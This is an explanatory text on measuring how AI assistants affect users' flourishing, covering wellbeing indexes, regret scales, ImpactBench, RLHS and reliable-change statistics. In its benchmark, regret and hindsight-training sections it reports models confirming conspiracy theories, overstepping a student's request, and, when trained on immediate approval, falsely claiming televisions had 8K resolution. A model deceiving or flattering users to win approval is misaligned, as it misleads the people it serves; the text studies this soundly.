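Daniel's choices can reveal how much weight he gives each part of his life. If he can't decide between one extra point for relationships and one and a half extra points for meaning, a point of relationships is worth 1.5 points of meaning to him. If he also values health and meaning equally, his weighted average change over the three months is (1.5 × −1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 3.5, or about −0.09.

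This method sets weights by the trade-offs people say they would accept rather than by a designer's opinion, which should appeal to a desire theorist. But respondents have to imagine how much a change would matter to them, and they can be badly mistaken, as were the people who wrongly expected Californians to be more satisfied with life. The index may also count some benefits twice. If Daniel wants closer friendships partly because they would make him happier, an index that includes both friendships and happiness may count some of that happiness under each. The weights for a national index are also averages, which might suit a government, but Daniel could care far more about his friends than the average American does. He could make the choices himself, though a few dozen answers would give only rough weights.

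### Letting the person name the parts

The Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL) takes both the areas of life it scores and their weights from the respondent. Researchers in Dublin developed it around 1990, mainly for use with patients. An interviewer asks the respondent to name the five areas of life that matter most to her. The respondent then rates how each is going, from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best possible).

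In the original version, she rates about 30 imaginary lives with different levels in her five areas, and a statistical model estimates each area's weight from its influence on her ratings. This can show, for instance, that someone who says family matters most in fact rates lives mainly by health. In a quicker version, she adjusts a disk with five colored segments until the size of each segment matches the importance of that area. The weights add to 100 percent, and the overall score is the weighted average.

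Here is how Ruth might have answered about her two months:

| Area Ruth named | Weight | Month before | Month with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 30% | 70 | 50 |
| Studies | 25% | 50 | 80 |
| Family | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| Health | 15% | 60 | 50 |
| Money | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| Weighted average | | 64.5 | 64.5 |

Her score doesn't change, just as her life satisfaction stayed at 7, but the table shows that the gain in her studies exactly offsets the losses with friends and health by her own weights. She should use the same weights for both months, since otherwise her score could rise just because she decided that exams matter more.

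A user who lists the parts of a good life for himself can still leave out something important. Someone who has drifted away from all his friends may no longer think to name friendship. An interviewer can prompt him, but the prompts will partly reflect the designer's choices about what belongs on the list. An assistant that conducts the interview might also steer him toward areas where it can help.

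Goal attainment scaling is more specific still. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced it in 1968 to evaluate community mental health programs. The person and a helper agree on a few goals in advance and describe five possible outcomes for each, from −2 (much worse than expected) through 0 (as expected) to +2 (much better than expected). After an agreed period, they record which description fits. The standard formula combines the outcomes:

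score = 50 + 10 × Σwx ÷ √(0.7 Σw² + 0.3 (Σw)²)

Here x is the outcome for a goal, w is its weight and Σ means the sum over all the goals. The 0.3 is the correlation that Kiresuk and Sherman assumed between the outcomes of different goals. A person who does exactly as well as expected on every goal scores 50.

Suppose Ruth had set two equally weighted goals: to get 70 percent on practice papers and to see friends once a week. She gets 85 percent, which she had defined as +2, but sees friends only every other week, which she had defined as −1. Her score is 50 + 10 × 1 ÷ √2.6, or about 56. If she had set only the study goal, her score would have been 70, the highest possible for one goal, even though she had seen her friends just as rarely.

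The descriptions are concrete, so someone else can often check the outcome, and Ruth doesn't have to rate her month from 0 to 10. But the score depends on how ambitious the goals were. An assistant that gets credit for high scores could encourage her to aim for 55 percent on practice papers instead of 70. It would be safer for Ruth to write the goals before she starts using the assistant.

### Whose values are on the list

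Every fixed list reflects somebody's view of a good life. A person who prefers to enjoy the present scores lower on VanderWeele's measure, because one of its questions counts delaying happiness as a virtue. He notes that religious people would almost certainly want to add communion with God. The main PERMA scores leave out health and virtue. VanderWeele also questions items on other scales, because too much optimism can distort people's view of reality and too much self-acceptance can keep them from improving their character.

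Butler and Kern respond that their measure is "descriptive – not prescriptive". They don't recommend an ideal profile, since different profiles may suit different people at different times. That defence is reasonable when Ruth fills in the questionnaire to learn about herself, but it fails once a developer trains an assistant to raise her scores, because the assistant will then treat higher engagement or accomplishment as better whether or not she agrees.

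A list can also lead to strong conclusions about products. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) consider how AI affects the same six domains and argue that developers should stop making most or all social and relational chatbots. They expect these chatbots to weaken people's face-to-face relationships in the long run, even if they relieve loneliness for a while. Someone who gave more weight to present happiness, or who had no realistic prospect of company, might judge Ruth's evening chats more favorably. The disagreement is partly about how the chats will affect her friendships, which a trial could help settle, and partly about how much those friendships should matter.

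### How often a person will answer

Long questionnaires also tire people. In an early study, Butler and Kern's participants took an average of 27 minutes to answer 199 questions, or about eight seconds per question. At that speed, VanderWeele's measure would take under two minutes, the PERMA-Profiler about three, and the longest version of Ryff's scales 16. Even with the PERMA-Profiler, a user who filled it in every week would answer nearly 1,200 questions a year, and might start copying last week's answers from memory. Many of its questions begin with "in general", so there is little point in asking them again after a few days.

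Shortening a questionnaire makes each score noisier. Even with three questions per part, the answers about engagement in Goodman and colleagues' study agreed with one another only moderately, with a consistency of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for meaning. Butler and Kern deliberately accepted some loss of reliability so that their few questions could cover different sides of each part. They left it to later studies to test whether the scores respond to attempts to improve people's lives. A sensible compromise for one user might be the full questionnaire every three months, with a few questions in between about the part of life the assistant seems most likely to harm, which for Ruth would be her friendships.

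### Benchmarks that score the model

Developers can test how a model behaves instead of using questionnaires. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the MIT Media Lab, combines 26 sets of tests into 809 metrics. Of these, 460 measure desirable behavior, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 measure harmful behavior, such as undermining users' other relationships.

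For each of 809 metrics, a language model wrote three situations, each in a teenage and an adult version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then played the user in conversations of up to six turns with each of ten models, for a total of 48,540 conversations. The simulated user had instructions to push the tested model toward failure, for example by demanding a direct answer when a good adviser would ask questions. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each conversation and decided whether the behavior was present.

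The models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7 percent of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behavior in 53.1 percent. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behavior only 16.3 percent of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked for a thesis statement and an outline, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended up writing the whole essay. Help like this could raise Ruth's satisfaction with an assistant while leaving her unprepared for her exam.

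The benchmark's totals also have a weighting problem. GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second at avoiding harm if every conversation counts equally, but fourth if every source benchmark counts equally. Luna also judged itself and its sibling GPT-5.6 Terra, and the two received the top scores, so the judging may be biased in their favor. Somewhat reassuringly, the majority verdict of outside experts matched Luna's in 83 percent of the cases compared.

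Even a perfect judge would score the model's behavior, not anyone's flourishing, because no real users take part. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a test of support for users' agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. An assistant could pass by suggesting that Ruth call a friend, even if she ignored the suggestion every night. It could also fail for telling a user to turn down a job offer, even if that was excellent advice. Because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, the failure rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. The benchmark is still useful for catching bad behavior before release, when there are no users to ask and nobody should test harmful replies on real teenagers.

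Asking real people about AI's effects doesn't fully solve the problem either, because they have to guess how their lives would have gone without it. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* reports that 79 percent of 1,025 Americans surveyed thought AI had a positive influence on their lives overall. VanderWeele and Teubner recommend randomized trials instead, and suggest using the 12-item measure in them. For example, a developer could randomly give some users a version of the assistant that more often encourages them to see friends, then compare the two groups' relationship scores six months later.

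## The case for asking what people regret or endorse afterwards

Ruth is glad that the assistant helped her study, and she wishes she had spent fewer evenings chatting with it. Unlike her other answers, each of these is about a particular thing the assistant did. Measuring the effect of one conversation on life satisfaction might take half a million users per group. But Ruth can say in ten seconds whether she regrets last Tuesday's conversation, and if she does, the developer knows which conversation to look at.

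A report of regret also contains a comparison. *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* (Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues, 2022) describes the economist Robert Sugden's account, in which regret combines a comparison between what happened and what would have happened after a different choice with self-blame for choosing badly. On this account, Ruth can regret the most pleasant part of her day because she thinks evenings with friends would have been better for her. The other four signals don't include this comparison, even though a developer wants to know whether Ruth is better off than she would have been without the assistant.

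But Ruth has to imagine that alternative, and she could be wrong about it. Her friends might have been busy on those evenings. Her answer also depends on whether she blames herself. If she lets the assistant decide something for her and it goes badly, she may feel angry at the assistant without regretting anything she did herself.

### One question at the end of the day

The simplest way to measure regret is to ask about it once, after a delay. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* with 17 Android users in the United States. For a week, software on their phones sampled periods of use. Whenever a participant opened an app in one of these periods, the software asked why, offering answers such as "communicate or interact with others" and "no specific goal", and then took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 p.m. the participants reviewed the screenshots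 from each session and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they regretted the session.

The researchers waited until the evening partly because regret involves comparing a session with other ways of spending the time, and people may need a while to make that comparison. Participants also had screenshots, so they didn't have to rely on memory alone.

Participants rated 3,946 app sessions. They most regretted sessions they had started with no specific goal, followed by those they had started in order to browse social media, and least regretted those in which they had wanted to get something done. To find out what participants did on social media, the team had GPT-4o classify 34,313 screenshots from five apps. In a test, its labels matched those of human raters on 79 percent of screenshots. Participants most regretted looking at comments and at posts an algorithm had recommended.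 When they opened a social media app to talk to someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60 percent of the time. They regretted sessions slightly more when they strayed from their intention.

One participant regretted using Facebook less when it was a deliberate break than when it was a way to procrastinate. Psychologists distinguish regret about how someone made a decision from regret about how it turned out, and the evening question covers both. A developer would need to know which kind Ruth has. If she regrets drifting into long chats, the assistant could ask after half an hour whether she wants to continue. That would not help if she chose the chats deliberately and regrets what they did to her friendships.

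The sample was tiny and included only people willing to let researchers see their screens. Reviewing a day's screenshots may also cause regret that people wouldn't otherwise have felt. Still, the method is cheap enough to use widely. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests that outside surveys of regret could check whether online platforms serve their users' long-term preferences.

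### The Decision Regret Scale

Medical researchers usually measure regret with more than one question. *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) tested a five-statement scale on four groups of patients. The scale measures "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision (Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, *Decision Regret Scale*) and is now available in several languages.

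Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, explain the scoring. Each answer runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and counts for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, with more points for more regret. The score is the average of the five. Here is how Ruth might answer about her two uses of the assistant:

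| Statement | Study help | Evening chats |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Strongly agree: 0 | Disagree: 75 |
| I regret the choice | Strongly disagree: 0 | Agree: 75 |
| I would choose the same again | Strongly agree: 0 | Disagree: 75 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Strongly disagree: 0 | Disagree: 25 |
| The decision was wise | Agree: 25 | Neither: 50 |
| Score | 5 | 60 |

After routine decisions, most regret scores are close to zero. Becerra-Perez and colleagues surveyed 258 Canadian patients two weeks after they saw a family doctor. The average score was 11.7, the median was 5, and 43 percent of patients scored 0. In *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, which covers a minor throat procedure, 61 percent scored 0.

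People report more regret about harder decisions. Patients in *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy* had an average regret score of 23.6, and 27 percent scored 0. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports on 1,373 Canadians who answered questions about the most difficult decision they had faced. Their average score was 28.8, and only about 16 percent scored 0.

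Low scores are hard to interpret. Someone who agrees that a decision was right and wise and disagrees that it was harmful or regrettable, but not strongly in either case, scores 25. Becerra-Perez and colleagues count scores from 5 to 25 as "mild regret", so some of the 45 percent of their patients in that range may have had no regret at all. They note that researchers haven't agreed on cutoffs. Because nobody can score below 0, the scale can't distinguish a patient who is content with a decision from one whose life it greatly improved. It is probably better at detecting bad advice than at showing how much good an assistant does.

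The scale is also a weak measure of how well someone's life is going. Brehaut and colleagues found correlations of only −0.25 to −0.27 between regret and overall quality of life, so one accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the other. We should expect a weak relationship, since one medical decision is a small part of most lives. But regret is only loosely related to the results of the decision, too. In *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost*, a study of 108 men with prostate cancer, those with worse bowel function had somewhat more regret, with a correlation of about 0.3, and the link with incontinence was weaker.

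Regret seems to depend more on how an outcome compares with expectations than on the outcome itself. VUMC's *Prostate cancer treatment regret* (2021) describes a study of 2,072 men with localized prostate cancer. Five years after diagnosis, 16 percent of those who had surgery regretted their treatment, compared with 11 percent of those who had radiotherapy and 7 percent of those whose doctors only monitored the cancer. The best predictor of regret was how the results compared with what the men had expected. The ASCO Post's *Disconnect between expectations and outcomes major factor in treatment related regret* reports that this comparison mattered more than the type of treatment or changes in the men's bladder, bowel and sexual function.

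An assistant could therefore reduce regret and help users by being honest about side effects, but it could also reduce regret without helping them by being too pessimistic. For example, Ruth would probably be delighted with a bare pass if the assistant had told her to expect a fail.

People also differ in how readily they look back on their choices. UBC Sauder's *Regret Scale* describes a different questionnaire, on which people report whether they generally wonder how things would have gone if they had chosen differently. If Ruth does, she may report more regret than her neighbour about equally good advice. This difference matters less when we compare her own answers about the study help and the chats.

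### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that users' immediate ratings often don't predict regret, which makes it more useful to ask about regret separately. The study used language models to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgements with the assistant's, or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

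The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and this was true of all three kinds of disempowerment.

In a few conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. Some users had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude drafted, and many regretted it at once. One typical comment was "It wasn't me." Others had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still believed the theories. Among rated conversations, those in which users had acted against their values got far fewer thumbs up than average, while those in which users had adopted false beliefs got more.

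So people may regret a bad message within the hour but never regret a false belief, because they would first have to discover that it is false. But the contrast in the ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier used expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values, so it naturally found unhappy users in that group. It also processed each conversation separately, and someone who comes to regret a message a month later has little reason to return and say so. We therefore don't know how many of the users who approved of these conversations later regretted them, though a developer could find out by asking them.

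### Regret as evidence about values

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed using regret to solve a more basic problem. Suppose we describe a person by a reward function R, which represents how much they value each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions. We can observe only the actions, p(R). A perfectly rational person with values R acts exactly like a perfectly *anti*-rational person with the opposite values, −R, who always picks the option they value least, so we can't tell the two apart by watching what they do.

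Ruth's evenings are a milder example of the problem. A record of them would look the same whether she chats because she values it more than seeing friends, or values her friends more and chooses badly.

Armstrong suggests assuming that when people express regret, they usually reveal what they value. This assumption is partly a decision about what to count as someone's values, and nobody can derive it from behavior. Milli and colleagues made a similar decision when they chose to trust the "See less often" button on Twitter. Under Armstrong's assumption, Ruth's regret is evidence that she values her friends more and chose badly.

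In Armstrong's example, a man says he is happy when he receives a sword and unhappy when he receives an iPhone. If we trust what he says, he prefers the sword. He might still be anti-rational, in that he wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails completely at lying. But if he also goes out of his way to get swords, the simplest explanation is that he wants them and is fairly good at getting what he wants.

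People don't always mean what they say about presents, especially to a formal relative who has just given them one. We could add rules about when regret is sincere, but that would complicate the explanation, and we relied on its simplicity to rule out the strange alternatives. Armstrong suggests also asking people whether the regret expressed in this sort of situation is usually genuine. He warns against relying on regret alone, since we could end up with an AI that merely minimizes it. Such an assistant might steer Ruth away from anything she could regret, including the exam.

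### Training on hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton (2025) tried training a chatbot on judgements people make after they know how things turned out. They did this because someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict its results, and the advice can distort that prediction.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable set is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If a chatbot raises her confidence in a set from 50 to 90 percent, the set's expected value to her rises from 0 to 0.8 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1), and she will probably rate the chatbot higher, even though the television hasn't changed. If she instead rates the chatbot after the set arrives and turns out to be 4K, the set's value is −1, however confident she was.

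In the paper's terms, the two ratings estimate the same utility U under different beliefs about the world:

foresight value = average of U over what the *user believes* after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U over what a *simulation predicts* without seeing the conversation

The chatbot can raise the first by making the user too optimistic, but it can't change the simulation's results through persuasion. Even an inaccurate simulation therefore gives the chatbot no incentive to exaggerate.

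Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so Liang and colleagues had one language model play the customer and simulate what happened after each decision. The simulated customer then said which of two conversations had served it better. They trained small open models on these preferences, and trained others on preferences the simulated customer gave before learning the outcome. For the second group, satisfaction rose throughout training while the actual value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. One model in that group claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three on offer did.

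The team then tested the trained models on 200 people, randomly assigning half to each version. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot questions from a set list, and decided whether to buy anything. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. Buyers could return the product, which counted as regret.

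| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who trains models on immediate approval. Right after the chat, people liked the two chatbots about equally, although one had given them much worse advice.

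This is good evidence for asking later in cases where one fact settles whether the advice was good. But the participants were shopping for imaginary products to meet requirements the researchers gave them. For Ruth's evening chats, a simulation would have to predict how her friendships will look in six months and how much she will care. Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulations. Even a better simulation wouldn't help with the possibility that Ruth, unlike the shopper, might want something different afterwards.

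### Glad either way

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined this problem in a 2009 paper on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. She was once deciding whether to work on the paper or go to a movie. She knew that the next day she would be glad if she had worked and would regret it if she had gone out, so she concluded that she should work. This reasoning seems sensible.

But if a teenager has a baby, she will love the child and be glad she had him. It doesn't follow that she should have one now, since she might do much better to wait until she is older. Her later gladness isn't a mistake, because loving this particular child gives her a good reason to prefer the life that contains him. She doesn't have that reason yet when she decides, though. Harman says something similar about parents choosing whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. They may reasonably be glad of whichever choice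 they make, because they will love the person their child becomes.

Suppose the assistant advises Ruth to move to another city, and she meets her husband there. She will almost certainly endorse the advice for the rest of her life because of how she feels about her husband. Her endorsement is therefore very weak evidence of whether the assistant had good reasons for its advice.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul asks us to imagine having the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that they love it and that no human can understand what it is like. Paul thinks some real choices, including whether to have a first child, are similar. We learn something from them that we couldn't have learned any other way, and they change what we care about. We can't predict our later verdict by imagining the new life, and a survey of vampires would show only that those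 who have already changed enjoy their new lives. Paul suggests that we can still choose such a life because we want to discover what it is like and who we would become.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), looks for a way to take both sets of values into account. His proposal is to combine the values of a person's earlier and later selves in a weighted sum. Suppose Ruth is considering a demanding job that would make her more ambitious:

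| Option | Value to Ruth now | Value to the Ruth who results |
|---|---|---|
| Take the demanding job | 4 | 9 |
| Stay where she is | 6 | 7 |

She will be happy with either choice later, so knowing that she would endorse the new job isn't enough to decide between them. If her present self gets 30 percent of the weight, taking the job scores 7.5 and staying scores 6.7. If her present self gets 70 percent, taking the job scores 5.5 and staying scores 6.3. The two options tie at 50 percent.

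The calculation assumes that a point means the same to both selves, which is hard to check. If the later Ruth is just more generous with high scores, she will get more influence than she should. The calculation also doesn't settle what the weights should be, but a developer who collects only retrospective endorsements has already given Ruth's present self a weight of zero.

### How memory and time change the answer

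Ruth's memory of the decision may change even if her values don't. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Because of this hindsight bias, Ruth may feel after failing the exam that anyone could have seen the study plan was wrong.

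This makes regret an unfair measure of risky advice. If an assistant recommends an operation that works nine times out of ten, one patient in ten will have good reason to be unhappy, and may well blame the advice. A developer can compare the amount of regret across thousands of patients with the amount expected from the odds, but can't do this for a single patient who has the operation once.

Memory can also make a choice look better than it was. In experiments published in 2000, Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson asked people to choose between two options, such as job candidates, that each had good and bad features. Participants later tended to credit their chosen option with more of the good features and the rejected one with more of the bad ones. Linda Henkel and Mather later found that people who were wrong about which option they had chosen showed the same bias toward the one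 they believed they had chosen.

These two biases often skew answers in opposite directions, but we have no reason to expect them to cancel out. If the question covers a whole month, the most intense and final moments, which dominate memory, will also influence the answer. A written record should help. Before Ruth follows an important piece of advice, she could write down what she expects to happen and what else she is considering, and reread this before she answers the regret question.

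The answer also depends on when the developer asks. Guo and colleagues describe a pattern that Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found in the 1990s: in the short term, people regret what they did more than what they failed to do, and in the long term the reverse is true. Suppose one assistant encourages its users to tell an estranged brother how they feel, and another advises them to let it go. After a week, the first assistant's users may well have more regret, since some of those conversations will have gone badly, but after ten years more of the regret may come from people who never called. A developer who always asks after a week will therefore tend to reward caution.

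It is unclear how long the developer would have to wait to see this reversal. In *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer*, scores on a version of the medical scale were reasonably stable over about 12 weeks, so asking again after three months may not be enough. The developer could also ask directly about omissions, since users can easily forget to mention something like a job they never applied for. For example, it could ask whether the user wishes the assistant had encouraged her to do anything.

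### When to trust the later verdict

A person's later verdict deserves the most weight when they have learned something relevant and still want the same things. The television shopper is the clearest case. Similarly, if Ruth finds out that the assistant invented a formula she had memorized, her new opinion of that study session should replace her old one.

Later verdicts are much less informative when the person hasn't learned anything since the conversation. The users who still believed in conspiracies that Claude had confirmed would presumably endorse those conversations a month later, but their endorsement would add almost nothing to any thumbs up they gave at the time. So it helps to ask people what they have found out since, as well as how they feel.

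If the choice changed what the person values, we should ask whether she would have been just as glad of the alternative. If so, as with the teenager's baby or Ruth's demanding job, her gladness is no reason to think she chose well. Regret would be better evidence, because if Ruth takes the job, becomes more ambitious and still wishes she hadn't taken it, the choice has failed even by the standards it gave her. For the same reason, regret is often stronger evidence than endorsement when people tend to remember their choices as better than they were, as long as the regret isn't just a reaction to bad luck.

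The hardest cases are those in which values change gradually. Suppose that a year from now Ruth no longer regrets her evening chats. She may have discovered that she needs less company than she thought, she may have lost touch with her friends and stopped missing them, or the assistant may have talked her out of her regret. Her later answer is the same in each case, so we need to know what she thought beforehand. The developer could ask her now, while she still misses her friends, whether she would want to become someone who doesn't. If she says no, her later contentment shouldn't count in the assistant's favor.

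## Can these measures detect a change in one person?

Between Ruth's two months, her accomplishment score rose by three points, her relationship score fell by two and her average momentary feeling fell by 0.6. We have treated these differences as real, but she would have answered some questions differently an hour later. A developer therefore needs to know how large a difference must be before it probably reflects a change in Ruth.

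### Real change and error

Repeated scores vary because people have different usual levels, because each person's feelings really change and because every answer contains some error.

To separate real changes from error, researchers ask several questions at each prompt. If Ruth's ratings of "happy", "relaxed" and "optimistic" all rise together between two prompts, they treat the shared rise as real. If only one of them rises, they treat that mostly as error. Within-person reliability is then

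within-person reliability = C ÷ (C + E/m)

C is the variance of the real changes within a person, E is the error variance of one question and m is the number of questions. Differences between people's usual levels don't appear in the formula. For the invented scale on which four people had usual levels from 20 to 80, C was 9 and E was 25, so one question has a reliability of 9/34, or 26 percent. Five similar questions would cut the error variance to 5 and raise the reliability to 9/14, or 64 percent.

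Comparing people's averages is much easier because errors also cancel across prompts. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, 782 Spanish students received 56 prompts each over two weeks, with five questions about positive feelings and four about negative ones. A student who answered everything therefore gave 280 ratings of positive feelings, which is how between-person reliability could reach 0.99 when within-person reliability, which concerns single prompts, was only 0.48. For negative feelings, within-person reliability was 0.59. Combining these figures with the variances in the study gives a rough split:

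| Feelings | Stable differences between students | Real change within a student | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Negative | 52% | 28% | 20% |

The split probably understates how well the ratings detect change. If a student always rates "happy" a point higher than "relaxed", the study's model seems to count that gap as error, even though a constant gap doesn't hide changes in her mood. When the researchers calculated consistency separately for each student, using an index that ignores constant gaps, it was above 0.60 for positive feelings in 87 percent of the students.

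Limberger, Störkel and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing affective states in everyday life*, removed these gaps and found within-person reliabilities from 0.68 to 0.77. They compared two kinds of question in two groups. One kind asks people to place themselves between two opposites, such as discontent and content, and the other asks how strongly they feel one emotion, such as guilt. A group of 353 young adults in Mannheim answered for a week, and a group of 51 women who frequently injured themselves answered for 15 days.

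The scales had similar reliabilities partly because some used more questions. Among the young adults, a typical question about a negative emotion shared only 28 percent of its within-person variation with the other negative questions, so nine were needed to reach a reliability of 0.78. A typical question that asked people to place their feelings between a pleasant and an unpleasant opposite shared 67 percent with others of its kind, and two were enough to reach 0.79. An assistant that asks only one question per prompt should therefore probably ask where the user's feelings fall between unpleasant and pleasant.

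Questions about single emotions also had floor effects, meaning many answers were already at or near the bottom of the scale. The young adults rated their negative feelings at 6.5 out of 100 on average, and 31 percent of them never changed their answer about feeling suspicious. Someone who already answers 0 for a negative feeling can't report an improvement. The women who injured themselves also gave some positive feelings low ratings, with "bold" averaging only 8 out of 100. *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* studied people without a clinical diagnosis and found that their ratings of loneliness and sadness fluctuated less than their ratings of cheerfulness. A week of prompts might therefore show little change in Ruth's loneliness, even though it is one of the things a developer would most want to know about.

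Limberger and colleagues also calculated an index of sensitivity to change, which divides the real variance within people by the real variance between them. It was 2.06 for the pleasant-unpleasant scale and 0.52 for negative emotions among the young adults. For negative emotions among the women who injured themselves, it was only 0.22. The real variance within each woman was about twice as large as in the young adults, but these women also differed far more from one another, which lowered the index. The index is therefore a poor guide to how well a measure can follow one person, because Ruth's record doesn't become less informative when other users become more varied.

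### The smallest change that stands out

The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the error in one score. We can estimate it by multiplying the standard deviation of people's scores by √(1 − reliability). A difference between two scores contains two errors, so its standard error is √2 times as large.

The reliable change index, which Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed in 1991, divides a person's change by this second standard error. If nothing has really changed, the result will be beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5 percent of the time. *Developing an Emotion- and Memory-Processing Group Intervention for PTSD with complex features*, a report on a trauma therapy, uses the equivalent formula for the smallest change that meets this standard. For the Satisfaction With Life Scale, we can use the standard deviation of 5.2 from Leipzig and a retest correlation of 0.82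 over two months, which Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, list from the scale's original paper:

standard error of measurement = 5.2 × √(1 − 0.82) ≈ 2.21

standard error of a difference = 2.21 × √2 ≈ 3.12

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × 3.12 ≈ 6.1

Scores on the scale run from 5 to 35, so the change must exceed a fifth of the range. If Ruth starts at 23, she would have to reach at least 30, which means raising her five answers by more than a point each on average.

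A smaller change in score doesn't show that nothing happened. If Ruth's true satisfaction rose by 3 points, the scale would register a reliable improvement only about one time in six. The index also doesn't measure whether a change is large enough to matter. Therapists often test that separately, for example by checking whether a patient's score has moved into the range typical of healthy people.

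The threshold depends heavily on which estimate of reliability we use. Krueger and Schkade list another two-month study with a retest correlation of 0.64, which would raise the threshold to 8.6 points. In Leipzig, the five answers had an internal consistency of 0.88, which would lower it to 5.0. Retest correlations make the scale look too noisy if people's lives changed between the tests. Internal consistency can make it look too precise, because a passing mood may raise all five answers in one sitting.

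The usual index also assumes the same amount of error at every score, a problem discussed in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* (Chalmers and Campbell, 2025). In simulations, this assumption made the index too strict near the ends of a scale and too lenient near the middle, where it gave too many false alarms. A more elaborate model can estimate a separate error for each person's score, but earlier simulations favored it only for questionnaires with about 20 questions or more, and the Satisfaction With Life Scale has five.

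### Six years of life satisfaction

Hinz and colleagues tested 4,999 people in Leipzig twice, six years apart, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.66. Over six years people marry, retire, fall ill and lose their partners, which can lower the correlation even if the scale measures satisfaction perfectly. Using the correlation as the reliability would give a smallest reliable change of 8.4 points, but it would count real changes as error.

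Dividing the observed correlation by the scale's reliability gives a rough estimate of the stability of people's true satisfaction. With a reliability of 0.82, the estimate is 0.66 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.80.

We can also estimate how much of the variation in people's changes over six years was real. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 4.29 points, although the group's average hardly moved. That is a variance of about 18.4, of which error accounts for about 9.7 (3.12²). The remaining 8.7, just under half, may be real change, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Hinz and colleagues report a more favorable figure, a consistency of 0.76 for the changes in the five answers.

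Researchers can't tell from two measurements which figure is right. With three or more, they can check whether scores drift further apart over time, which suggests real change, or differ by about the same amount however long the gap, which suggests error. Krueger and Schkade describe a study in which Eid and Diener tested 249 students three times, four weeks apart. After separating out passing influences, Eid and Diener estimated the stability of life satisfaction at around 0.90.

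### How many prompts are enough

An average of momentary feelings has a different weakness. A week of prompts covers only a few moments, so even if every answer is accurate, another set of moments would have given a different average. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* identifies this sampling error as a major source of unreliability in people's averages.

Suppose a user answers five prompts a day, or 35 a week, on a scale from 0 to 10. Her ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, which includes both real swings in mood and error. Each rating also tends to resemble the one before, with a correlation of 0.3. This autocorrelation means that 35 answers contain less information than 35 unrelated ones would. A standard approximation gives:

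effective number of answers = 35 × (1 − 0.3) ÷ (1 + 0.3) ≈ 18.8

standard error of the weekly average = 1.5 ÷ √18.8 ≈ 0.346

smallest reliable difference between two weeks = 1.96 × √2 × 0.346 ≈ 0.96

Two weekly averages must differ by nearly a point before we can treat the difference as a change. If we ignored the autocorrelation, that threshold would be 0.70, and we would detect too many changes that hadn't happened.

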